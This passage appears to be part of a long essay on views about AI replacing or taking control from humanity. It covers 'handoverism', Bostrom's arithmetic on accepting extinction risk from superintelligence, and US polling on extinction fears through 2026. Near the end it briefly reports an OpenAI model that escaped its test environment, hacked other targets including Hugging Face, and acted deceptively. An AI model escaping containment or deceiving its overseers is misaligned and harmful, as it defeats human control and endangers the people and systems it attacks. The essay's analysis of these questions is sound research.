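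The astronomer Milan Ćirković is friendlier to new kinds of mind, and he objects to the idea that they would have to replace humanity. *The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković, 2026) responds to the critic Adam Kirsch, who treats antihumanism and transhumanism as halves of one revolt against humanity. Antihumanists want people to disappear for the planet's sake, while transhumanists want to turn into something else. The New York Review of Books sums up the choice as falling on our swords or becoming AI-enhanced "Technomenschen".

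Ćirković denies that antihumanism and transhumanism are symmetrical. If antihumanists got their way, nobody would be left to make any further choices. Transhumanists want to keep human values and add to them, and he says most of them do not see the extinction of ordinary people as necessary, unavoidable or desirable. He also argues that evolution seldom works by replacement. Bacteria survived after more complex cells appeared, and birds diversified alongside mammals, often in the same ecosystems.

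These examples show that older forms of life can survive the arrival of new ones, but not that people probably would. Plenty of species have died out after a stronger competitor arrived. Ćirković dismisses as "unsupported nonsense" the inference that AI will exterminate people because it is the next step in evolution, and cites Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But their fear depends on what goals a superintelligence would have and what it would do to achieve them, not on a theory of evolution, and fossils can't settle those questions.

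He also quotes Robin Hanson, who wrote in 2023 that future AIs are "literally our descendants" and that natural selection favours creatures that side with their descendants. But AIs will not carry our genes, so they are probably not descendants in the sense that matters for ordinary natural selection. Even if they were, people often have good reasons to ignore what natural selection favours, for example when they use contraception.

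### How many people hold the view

Price called this view a niche position in the AI world. Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer who works at Microsoft and often criticises Silicon Valley, told him that AI researchers often talked this way at dinners and parties, and that some of them thought having children made people too committed to the human species. Lanier thought the believers were few but held positions "of great influence". Shapiro, writing a year later, described a "growing, but still small" chorus but, like Price and Lanier, gave no number.

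By December 2026, an estimate was circulating that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handing control to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, credits it to the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo and writes that the view is even more common inside AI companies. Teslo (2026) had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing *Handing over humanity*, and she drew on what people there had told her. The figure is therefore anecdotal. Her contacts may have been unusually willing to talk about the subject, or unusually gloomy, and there was no sample from which to calculate a margin of error.

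Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, defines handoverism as the idea that humanity "will, or should" hand control of its future to AI, gently and by choice. This differs from accepting humanity's replacement, because people living under a benevolent AI would have lost control but would still be alive. The definition also covers both people who predict a handover and people who want one. Teslo's first example is a man at a large AI company who told her that rule by AI was "not my preferred outcome", only much better than everybody dying. A pollster could count him as a supporter of handover, although he fears extinction and has just given up on the alternatives.

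There is even less evidence about the public. Williams calls handover extremely unpopular. Torres writes that approximately all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a takeover by superintelligence. That can't be literally true, because Torres has spent years writing about people who want one. The closest survey result is probably Jones and Skiena's finding that most Americans disagreed that AGI should have the same rights as a human being. People who would refuse a machine equal rights are unlikely to want it to take humanity's place. But some of them may have been picturing a clever chatbot, and might answer differently about a machine that could suffer.

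The view may be more common among people who build AI than among everyone else. Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that working on AI while believing it may be catastrophic is painful, and that people look for ideas that relieve the pain. One such idea is that replacement by machines is good, which leaves them nothing to feel guilty about. He thinks most find relief in other ideas, such as that the risk is low or that it is better for the good guys to build AI first. His explanation fits what Lanier and Teslo heard, but so does the possibility that people who already held the view were more likely to go into AI. A survey could separate the two explanations by asking developers what they believed before they took the job.

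## Indifference to what happens to other people

"Gray apocalypse" is a rare label for not minding the end of the human era because one cares little about other people's fate. The term has no settled definition. It does not fit supporters of the successor view, or people who fear extinction but do nothing about it.

Four attitudes are easy to confuse. Some people care only about themselves. Others hold the person-affecting view and care about everybody now alive, but not about people who might never be born. Some may care about nobody, not even themselves, while others want destruction.

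Suppose a superintelligence is about to kill everyone on Earth, and four people are each offered a comfortable seat on a ship to another planet. A selfish man takes the seat and stops worrying. A woman who cares about everybody alive is as horrified as before. A man who cares about nobody may not board, and someone who wants destruction might board to watch it. Before the offer, the selfish man might have campaigned against superintelligence as hard as any safety researcher, because he was going to die too. His indifference to other people shows only when his interests differ from theirs. The label "gray apocalypse" fits the selfish man and the man who cares about nobody, but not the other two.

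### Betting one's own life

A superintelligence that might kill everyone might also cure ageing, so a selfish person has reason both to want one and to fear it. Let *N* be the number of years he has left without it, *M* the number he would have left if all went well, and *x* the chance that it kills him at once. If he takes the gamble, he lives (1 − *x*) × *M* years on average, which is more than *N* whenever *x* is below 1 − *N*/*M*.

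In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) sets *N* at 40 and *M* at 1,400. The 40 is roughly global life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age (a little over 30). For the 1,400, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in any year is about 0.07%. At that constant rate, people would live an average of 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years. The limit is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

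At a risk of exactly 97%, the gamble gives an average of 42 years, slightly better than 40. But if a hundred people each gambled separately, about 97 would die at once and three would live for many centuries. Age makes little difference to the limit, which is 99.6% for someone with 5 years left and 95.7% for someone with 60.

The limit depends heavily on *M*. If a superintelligence added only 20 years, making *M* 60, the selfish man should refuse any risk above 33%.

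The limit also depends on how much he cares about the distant future. If he discounts future years at 3% a year, a year of life 23 years from now is worth half as much to him as this year. His 40 years are then worth about 18 present years, and the 1,400 years are worth only about 33, because he gives almost no weight to anything after the first century or two. The limit falls to 44%. If he also expects life with a superintelligence to be twice as good, it rises to 72%.

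Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails, even with $10,000 or an extra year added for heads. Under the formula they should accept, since when *M* is twice *N* the highest acceptable risk of death is exactly 50%, and any bonus makes the toss worth taking. Most people evidently value the thousandth year less than the next one. Health economists have estimated how quickly the value of extra years falls, and on a middling estimate a life's value is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Applied to 40 and 1,400 years, this lowers the limit only from 97% to about 93%, because 1,400 is so much larger than 40. For the coin toss, it lowers the limit from 50% to 40%, so a person offered the toss should refuse.

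### The option of waiting

So far the selfish man has had to choose between a launch now and no launch ever. Being able to wait for a safer attempt changes his answer far more than a smaller prize does. If safety researchers reduce the risk by a tenth every year, he should want an immediate launch only when the risk is already below about 19%, according to Bostrom's simplest model of timing, which has no discounting. With the 3% discount rate, the threshold is about 15%.

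A person who gambled at once, at a 97% risk, would gain an average of 42 more years of life. If he waited about 16 years, until the risk had fallen to 19%, the average would be about 780, even allowing for the roughly one in three chance that he would die of something else in the meantime. Accepting a 97% risk therefore makes sense only for someone who will never get another chance.

Bostrom finds that very fast and very slow progress in safety both favour an early launch, because a short wait is enough when progress is fast and a long wait achieves little when it is slow. Most of the best delays he calculates are in single-digit years. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström points to cases in which the recommendation is to launch immediately despite a 95% risk. In the simplest timing model, launching immediately at that risk is right only if waiting lowers the risk by less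 than about 0.06% a year.

If the launch can be delayed, the risk a person should accept depends heavily on their age. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, someone with 5 years left should want to launch immediately at any risk up to 65%, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait until it falls to 13%. A selfish old man in charge of the launch would therefore endanger the young even if his calculations were correct. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to hurry. But he guesses that this is roughly how it balances out, because many old people would rather wait for their grandchildren's sake and many young people would hurry for their parents' sake. His guess assumes that people love their families, so it doesn't apply to someone who cares only about himself.

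Selfishness can also make a person extremely cautious. *How much should we value life?*, a 2021 essay, argues that even a 10% chance of living 100,000 years after the singularity gives a person an expected 10,000 years. It puts the cost of the risk of dying in a car at about $250 a year for someone who expects 50 more years, and at $25,000 for someone with 10,000 years at stake. It concludes that driving is probably not worth it, and notes with surprise that few people think this way. If the essay is right about how much life is at stake, a selfish believer in the singularity should avoid everyday risks and prefer that the technology be developed slowly, unless he is too old to wait for it.

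A risk that suits one person may be much too high for everyone together. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. He concluded that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk. For example, a selfish ruler who will launch a superintelligence once the risk is below 20% would wait at 30%. If researchers then gave him a technique that halved the risk, he would launch, and everyone else would face a 15% chance of death that they would not otherwise have faced that day.

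### Everyone alive, and everyone who might live later

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which leaves aside the interests of future generations, to see what follows from it, not to argue for selfishness. He opens the version he posted on an online forum by saying that deciding which timeline is best overall would mean considering other important factors too. He also denies that his analysis implies any particular policy. For people who want a practical upshot anyway, he offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then be ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully. He expects such a pause to be unusually valuable because researchers could then test the real system, but he also lists many ways it could go wrong, such as moving the work to military programmes or less scrupulous countries.

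The paper considers everyone alive, but it is easy to mistake for a defence of selfishness because the arithmetic is the same. If everyone has the same 40 years to lose and the same 1,400 to gain, adding up 8.3 billion identical gambles doesn't change the limit of 97%. Selfishness and concern for everyone give different answers when people's fates differ. A selfish man would accept 1,400 years of life on condition that everybody else dies, but someone who cares about all existing people would refuse. The deal gains 1,360 years of life and loses about 8.3 billion × 40, or 332 billion.

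The person-affecting calculation is harder to defend if the risk stands for the expected fraction of people who die, as Bostrom allows in a footnote. A 96% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certainty that 96% of people die, provided survivors live 1,400 years. Both give an average of 56 years, which is more than 40, so both are acceptable under the simple formula. But the second is a plan to kill about 8 billion people for the benefit of the rest. Few people who care about everyone alive would agree to it, because they care about how people come to die and who benefits, as well as about the total number of years.

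Concern for future generations changes the answer much more. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes an earlier estimate by Bostrom that humanity's future could contain at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. About 170,000 people die every day, so about 620 million would die during a ten-year delay. Even if each of them would otherwise have lived another 1,400 years, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by a little more than one in a million. Someone who gave each future life only a millionth of the weight of a present one would still value those future lives as much as 10 billion present ones, which is more than the number of people now alive.

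These figures depend on an uncertain estimate of the future and on whether we owe anything to people who may never exist. Supporters of the person-affecting view say we don't. Häggström finds that position very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work on the far future helped persuade many people of the opposite.

### Betting other people's lives

Bostrom compares superintelligence to surgery on a heart patient who will soon die without an operation but might die during it. He objects to the comparison with Russian roulette. The heart patient chooses for himself, but whoever launches a superintelligence would be operating on 8.3 billion people, including healthy children and adults who had refused. A surgeon who operates on someone against her will does wrong even if the operation improves her life expectancy, so a higher average life expectancy cannot justify the launch without some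 form of consent.

Defenders of a launch can reply that waiting also leads to deaths. The 170,000 people who die each day did not agree to a delay, and Bostrom notes that if nobody builds a superintelligence, everyone now alive will die anyway. This is a good argument that waiting needs justification, but it doesn't make the two choices morally equivalent. Most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, and a person who votes for caution does not kill the patients who die of old age that year.

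Another possible reply is that governments often impose risks on people who have not agreed to them, for example by allowing cars, which kill some pedestrians. But the risk to each pedestrian is small, and voters can remove the officials who set the speed limit. If a launch killed everyone, no voters would be left to remove the government. A public vote before a launch would come closer to consent than a company's decision, but it would still override the minority and exclude children.

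The objection that other people have not consented would not persuade the selfish man, because he does not care whether they consent, but it gives everyone else a reason to stop him.

### Five men and their guards

The writer Douglas Rushkoff (2018), in *How tech's richest plan to save themselves after the apocalypse*, describes meeting people who seemed indifferent to what happens to others. In 2017 somebody offered him about half his annual salary as a professor to speak at a private resort about the future of technology. He expected an audience of a hundred or so investment bankers. Instead, five very rich men from the hedge-fund world sat down with him and asked questions.

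The men wanted to know whether New Zealand or Alaska would suffer less from climate change, and whether Ray Kurzweil's consciousness would survive a move into a computer. Then the head of a brokerage, who had nearly finished building an underground bunker, asked how he could keep his guards obedient after "the Event", the men's name for whatever caused society to collapse, perhaps a nuclear explosion, a virus or a computer hack. They spent the rest of the hour on his question. They considered locking up the food supply so that only they could open it, making the guards wear "disciplinary collars", or replacing the guards with robots.

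Rushkoff concluded that, for these men, the future of technology was about escape. His account supports the claim that at least a few rich people have thought in detail about surviving a disaster that kills many others, but it is weak evidence that they are indifferent to those deaths. People can prepare for a disaster and still care about its victims, and these men may have thought they could do nothing to prevent the Event. The collars are more troubling, because a man who plans to put one on his guard probably cares little about what the guard wants.

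He is also the article's only witness. He doesn't name any of the five men, he was already critical of their industry, and men who arrange a private talk about the future may be unusually preoccupied with disaster. So his story can't show how common their attitude is, even among hedge-fund managers. The list of possible Events also didn't include a superintelligence, against which a bunker might not protect them.

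A shelter that did work would make a selfish person more willing to gamble. If a superintelligence would add only 20 years to the 40 he has left, he should refuse any risk of catastrophe above 33% without a shelter. If a bunker gave him an even chance of surviving the catastrophe and living out his 40 years, he should accept any risk up to 50%. The people outside would face the extra risk without a bunker. This matters only if someone with a shelter can influence the launch, as a very rich investor in AI might.

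### How bad people think extinction would be

The question that comes closest to measuring indifference is in the first study by Schubert and colleagues, which asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad. Of these, 143 (78%) said it would and 40 (22%) said it would not. Even if the sample had been random, the margin of error would be about 6 points.

The 40 participants who did not call extinction bad were not all indifferent. Some may have made a moral judgement that other animals would be better off without people, or that people would be better off not existing. All the participants rated how strongly they felt that extinction needs to be prevented, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very strongly), and the average was 6.01. Even if all 143 who called extinction bad had answered 7, the other 40 would have had to average about 2.5, so at least some of them still wanted it prevented.

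Participants in this study expected the future, if humanity survived, to be about as good as the present. The better they expected that future to be, the worse they thought extinction was (*r* = 0.51). This suggests that some people who sound unconcerned about humanity's survival are simply pessimistic about the future.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber then tested an idea of the philosopher Derek Parfit's. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everybody who cares about human life will rank them in that order, from best to worst. But someone who thinks mainly of the victims will see a bigger difference between the first two outcomes than between the last two. The last difference will seem bigger to someone who thinks mainly of humanity's lost future, because survivors could rebuild. The researchers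 describe people who make this second judgement as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions of the question and later repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The percentages include only participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| What participants compared | British who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who found extinction uniquely bad |
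|---|---|---|
| Deaths of 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| Deaths of 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility in 80% or 100% of people | 47% | 29% |
| Deaths of people, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Deaths of people, with a very long and happy future for any survivors | 77% | 67% |

Without a prompt, about one person in five found extinction uniquely bad. The share rose when the catastrophe involved less suffering for people alive today, or when participants had the long term in mind. When the catastrophe was sterility, the rise among the Americans was small enough to be due to chance. Among people who had made preventing extinction their main cause, 24 of the 28 (86%) who read the plain version and ranked the outcomes in the expected order found extinction uniquely bad.

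The experiment suggests that most people do care whether humanity survives, despite the 23% and 19%. The participants behind those figures put most weight on the billions of deaths in the first catastrophe, as one would expect from people who care about the victims. Their answers are close to the person-affecting view. The answers also changed a good deal after participants read a few extra sentences, so many had probably not thought about the question before.

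The people who gave a different order are more puzzling. They made up 17% of the British and 12% of the Americans who read the plain version, and 34% of 99 Oxford students in a further study. Some may have misread the instructions. Others may have thought it kinder for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to be left alive after the rest had died, and a few may have wanted a catastrophe. The researchers did not ask this group the follow-up question, so there is no way to tell how many people each explanation fits.

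*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants thought society should devote far more resources to preventing human extinction, so they were not indifferent to it, but they treated it as one serious problem among several. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, while people thought it would have to be around 30% before prevention became the highest priority. Giving them reasons to rank it higher made little difference.

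### Looking forward to the end

Some people expect the world to end soon and think this will be good. Matthew Billet and three other psychologists measured such beliefs in *End of world beliefs are common* (2026). They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then gave it to 1,409 American adults from six groups: Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

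Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, describes a questionnaire on five beliefs about the end of the world. Participants reported how soon they thought it would come, whether people would cause it, whether a god or another supernatural force would, how much influence they had over it themselves, and whether it would ultimately be good or bad. Each participant then read about one of five kinds of global risk, chosen at random, including a technological kind that covered unregulated AI.

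According to IFLScience's *Nearly a third of Americans believe that the world will end*, 28.9% of participants agreed that the end would come in their lifetime, and younger people were more likely to think so. The psychologists chose participants to cover six religious groups, so this figure may differ from the share of all Americans. It is also a forecast, and people who make it may dread the end, welcome it or be indifferent to it.

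The question about whether the end would be good or bad is more useful. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims tended to see the end of the world more positively than other groups, as a necessary step towards something better, while people with no religion did not see it positively. This older sense of apocalypse resembles what Kurzweil's readers hoped for from the singularity, although Billet's participants were judging the end of the world in general, not a machine takeover.

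Petrova reports that people who saw the end as good were more willing to tolerate the global risk they had read about. Such a person could easily look indifferent on a single question about AI. But they also gave more support to extreme action against the risk, namely spending 10% of US GDP, imposing martial law or overthrowing the government. The researchers found this puzzling. People who look forward to a complete transformation may also like the idea of overthrowing the government, whatever the reason for it. People who did not care about the risk would have little reason to support martial law.

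To explain the tolerance, Billet told the German broadcaster DW that people can put up with threats that distress others if they believe that their actions matter in the apocalypse and that a utopia will follow. *Belief in the immortal soul* (Levesque, 2016) describes five studies with a similar result. People who believed literally in an immortal soul found the end of the world easier to accept than people who hoped to live on only symbolically. Like the man with a seat on the ship, the literal believers expect to survive. But they may also expect everyone they love to be there, in which case their calm isn't selfish.

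Even despair about the future is poor evidence of indifference. Reason's *The End of Doom* discusses an Australian study of people who thought humanity was likely to go extinct soon. Most of them endorsed a response the researchers labelled nihilism, but most also endorsed activism.

### Wanting to burn it down

In *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (2023), the political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux used eight studies of people in the United States to examine those who seem to want destruction. They measured the need for chaos by asking how far people agreed with statements such as "I think society should be burned to the ground". Those who scored higher were more willing to share hostile rumours about politicians, even after accounting for party loyalty.

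Petersen and his colleagues think this need arises when people who want status feel that society has shut them out. If so, it is almost the opposite of indifference, because people who want to destroy the political order so that they can rise in the next one need others to survive and look up to them. A superintelligence that killed everybody would defeat that purpose. Even the statement that describes a fantasy of a natural disaster killing most of humanity has a small group surviving to start again.

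Surveys also tend to exaggerate how common such rare attitudes are. Suppose 1% of people want society to burn, and 3% of respondents click "agree" or "disagree" at random. Half of the random clickers will agree, bringing the total who agree to about 2.5%, most of whom have no such wish. Researchers can remove some careless respondents with attention checks, as Schubert, Caviola and Faber did, but people who agree because they think it is funny will pass them.

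A clearer measure of indifference would need to exclude self-interest. Researchers could ask how bad it would be if machines painlessly killed everyone two hundred years from now, when the respondent and everyone she knows will be dead. They would then have to ask people who said "not bad" why, to separate indifference from the successor view, the person-affecting view and the belief that life is mostly suffering. A project funded by the US National Science Foundation, running from May 2025 to April 2028, may come closer to such a measure than earlier work. ORI's *The End of the World*, which describes the project, raises the possibility that some people are indifferent to extinction or even positive about it. The investigators plan nationally representative surveys, experiments and focus groups, and call their work the first systematic study of the subject.

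## January 2025 to early September 2026: fear of extinction spreads and divides by party

At the start of 2025, Americans were less worried about AI ending the human race than they had been in spring 2023. The worry returned over the next twenty months, and by September 2026 it was much more common among liberals than among conservatives. During those months, the head of OpenAI wrote that the takeoff had begun and was going smoothly, two researchers published a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, and a campaign group collected signatures from famous people for a ban on it.

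### A gentle singularity or the end of everyone

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a cheerful blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, on 10 June 2025. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote (Altman, 2025). Nothing can return from beyond a black hole's event horizon, so the metaphor suggests that it was already too late to turn back. But Altman also found the approach to superintelligence "much less weird" so far than it seemed it should be. This is close to the apocalypse view, but without the upheaval that usually comes before the better world.

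Nearly 600,000 people read Altman's essay, according to Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026), which mocked it for presenting AI as "all upside". The writer fasterplease shares much of Altman's optimism about growth, but in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* called him "hardly a disinterested observer" and read the essay as an attempt to persuade. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts but argued that things would by default turn out badly. These reactions come from professional commentators, so we can infer little from them about other readers.

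In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI, including this kind of optimistic message, to groups of liberal and conservative men and women, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants did not believe many of the promised miracles in health, longevity, food production and the economy. However, Engagious was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, and a company selling the optimistic case might have written a better script for it.

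In September 2025, Yudkowsky, who in 1999 had wanted to hurry the singularity, and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would have goals that nobody intended and would kill everyone in pursuing them, so governments should stop companies from building one. They agree with Altman that people can build a superintelligence, but disagree with him about what it would do.

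The book had no visible effect on public opinion as a whole. YouGov found that 43% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race in June 2025, before publication, and 45% in April 2026, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But these polls could easily miss even a large effect on the book's readers. If a million American adults had read it and all of them had become worried for the first time, the national figure would have risen by only about 0.4 points.

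In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the group behind the 2023 letter asking for a pause, released a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The signatories, who agreed on little else, wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also mentions five Nobel laureates, the businessman Richard Branson and the actor Stephen Fry. FLI said in its press release that the signatories still wanted controllable AI tools for problems in health, energy and education.

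### The poll released with the statement

FLI published a poll alongside the statement. The firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through a panel. The firm's report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), does not name a client. FLI presumably paid for the poll, since its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether this was OK, and added, "We did". Transformer disclosed in its article that FLI also funds Transformer's publisher.

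Before answering, respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", which is close to what specialists call superintelligence. They read that some companies intended to build it and that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They also read that supporters promised "enormous benefits" and critics warned of "extreme risks". The description included both views, but it probably alarmed people who had never heard of the subject.

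Thirty per cent then said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Sixteen per cent wanted companies to carry on as normal or go as fast as possible. The first two groups make up the 64% who rejected development under current conditions, but the second group might welcome superhuman AI if engineers solved the safety problem, which nobody had done.

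Respondents also rated reasons for building advanced AI. While 83% said curing diseases was a good reason to build expert-level AI, only 58% said the same about superhuman AI "ending disease, aging, and death", which is Kurzweil's central promise, and 22% called that a bad reason. The greater power of superhuman AI probably doesn't fully explain the drop, because nearly equal shares said competition with other countries was a good reason to build each kind of AI (60% and 59%).

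Among respondents, 66% called humanity's potential extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 23% called it a bad one. Between 22% and 24% gave that second answer about each risk on the list, including concentration of power, so the 23% probably weren't saying that they don't mind extinction. They may have doubted all the risks, or wanted the technology anyway. Some may have misunderstood the wording, since "a bad reason not to develop" takes a moment to work out.

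### Expecting the end and ranking it low

YouGov surveyed 1,770 US adults for Yahoo News in October 2025. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it was somewhat or very likely to become so advanced that people could no longer control it. Among those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

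SmarterArticles argues that if most people really believe AI will probably destroy them, one would expect boycotts, huge petitions and pressure on Congress. Yet the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety, in London on 28 February 2026, drew about 300 people. A British march is a poor test of American beliefs, but the general point is fair. "Somewhat likely" is also an easy answer to give. In August 2025, when YouGov's *Survey* (2025) let people pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, they most often chose nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%).

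The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and also ranked AI that highly. This is roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction, so they were hardly more likely than voters in general to prioritise AI. The other 4% who ranked AI highly did not think extinction likely and must have had different reasons, perhaps jobs or data centres. The calculation is rough because the figures are rounded, but fear of extinction seems to have had very little influence on which issues voters chose.

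"Don't care" in the headline overstates this. A voter who can pick only two issues may choose food prices and her mother's medical care and still dread superintelligence, particularly if she thinks no candidate can do anything about it. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their lives. He compares it with the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the court ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that overturning the ruling would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened.

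In March 2026 Gallup asked Americans how much they worried about 16 national problems, and healthcare came top, with 61% worrying a great deal. AI was not on the list, so the poll did not measure worry about it, though SmarterArticles takes its absence as a sign that people don't raise it as a concern.

Pew has been asking about AI in daily life for longer. The share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about its growing use rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% by mid-2026. Pew had already found 52% in the summer of 2023, although SmarterArticles describes a steady rise. On this measure, the big change came in the months around ChatGPT's release, and the national figure was the same three years later.

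### YouGov's question from 2023 to 2026

YouGov has asked about extinction often enough to show a trend. It asks how concerned people are that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and they can answer very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned, or not sure. The series began on 3 April 2023 with a poll of 20,810 adults, reported in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). YouGov polled another 1,989 that November. The lowest result, from a poll of 1,110 adults around the start of December 2024, appears in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. YouGov (2025) gives the results for March and June 2025, and YouGov's *Survey* (2026) gives those for spring 2026.

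| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

The later polls had about 1,100 respondents each, so a difference of less than about 5 or 6 points between two of them may be due to chance. The rise from 36% to 45% is larger than that, but it only brought concern back to where it was in April 2023, days after the letter calling for a pause. Fear has therefore spread since late 2024, but not since the series began. From the first poll to spring 2026, the share who were very concerned hardly moved, from 19% to 18%, while the share who were unsure rose from 13% to 18%.

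Asking about technology in general gave a similar result. In a YouGov survey of 2,177 adult citizens in February and March 2026, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. This wording covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as well as AI, yet the figure was not much higher than for AI alone, perhaps because a specific danger is easier to worry about than an unspecified one.

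### Liberals and conservatives move apart

Concern about extinction rose much more among liberals than among the public as a whole. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals were concerned about extinction from AI in 2023, compared with 45% of conservatives. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

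Chance is unlikely to explain this. A poll of 1,100 people would include roughly 300 liberals and 340 conservatives, so the margin of error on the gap between them would be about 10 points after allowing for weighting. The change was also big enough to affect the national result. In May 2026, 27% of adults polled by CBS News/YouGov (2026) were liberal and 31% were conservative. With those shares, a 19-point rise among liberals and a 1-point fall among conservatives would add about 5 points to the national total, even if nobody else changed their mind.

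A new wave of public warnings from insiders at AI companies began on 8 September 2026, and YouGov seems to have published its comparison that same month. The 61% may therefore include some reaction to those warnings, so it is not a reliable measure of what liberals thought beforehand.

YouGov's earlier polls avoid this problem, although they compare parties, which overlap only partly with ideology. In the February–March survey about "a technology", 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned, a gap slightly larger than chance would usually produce. A month later, in the survey about AI, the figures were 52% and 48%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Independents were the least concerned, at 38%. Democrats were therefore probably somewhat more worried than Republicans by the spring. The wide split either came later or exists mainly between liberals and conservatives, in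 which case the gap between parties would be smaller because many Democrats are moderates. After the warnings, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

One possible explanation is that people fear a powerful technology more when their opponents run the country. Joe Biden was president in 2023 and Donald Trump from January 2025. In a Pew analysis reposted by prorevnews (2026), Republicans had been more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI since 2021. By June 2025, the share of Republicans who felt this way had fallen 9 points from 2023, to 50%, while the share of Democrats had risen to 51%. Trust follows the same pattern. In early 2026, YouGov found that 50% of Republicans but only 29% of Democrats trusted the US government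 at least somewhat to use technology responsibly, while 77% of Republicans and 47% of Democrats trusted the military to do so.

This explains the direction of the change, but it fits general unease about AI better than fear of extinction. If conservatives felt safer with Trump in office, their fear of extinction should have fallen, but it barely did. A machine that escapes human control is also dangerous whoever is president, though liberals might reply that a government they distrust is less likely to stop companies from building one.

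Another explanation is that liberals trust the people giving the warnings more. In its first sessions, on 28 and 29 July 2026, Engagious told participants that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had themselves warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the August sessions, the firm instead told participants about an OpenAI model that had escaped its isolated test environment, hacked other targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and liberals and conservatives alike began to take future risks more seriously.

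The two rounds were not a controlled experiment, since different people may have attended and Engagious had changed other parts of the script, for example by openly admitting that the risks sounded like science fiction. A handful of focus groups also can't show what all liberals think. Deference to experts alone would not easily explain why liberals were no more worried than conservatives in 2023, when famous researchers and executives were already warning of the danger. The Hugging Face incident probably did little to cause the national split, since most participants hadn't heard of it a few weeks before September. It had reached business readers by 27 July, when Fortune's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) contrasted it with Altman's optimism.

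Liberals may also dislike AI for other reasons, which could make their answers about extinction more pessimistic. YouGov found that Democrats were far more concerned than Republicans about technology's effects on the environment (75% to 39%), and on economic inequality and discrimination (70% to 44% for each). But in October 2025 Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes psychological research, measured 16 concerns about AI and found that politics had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. Conservatives were only slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. If dislike of AI has increased liberals' fear of extinction, it must have done so mostly after that survey.

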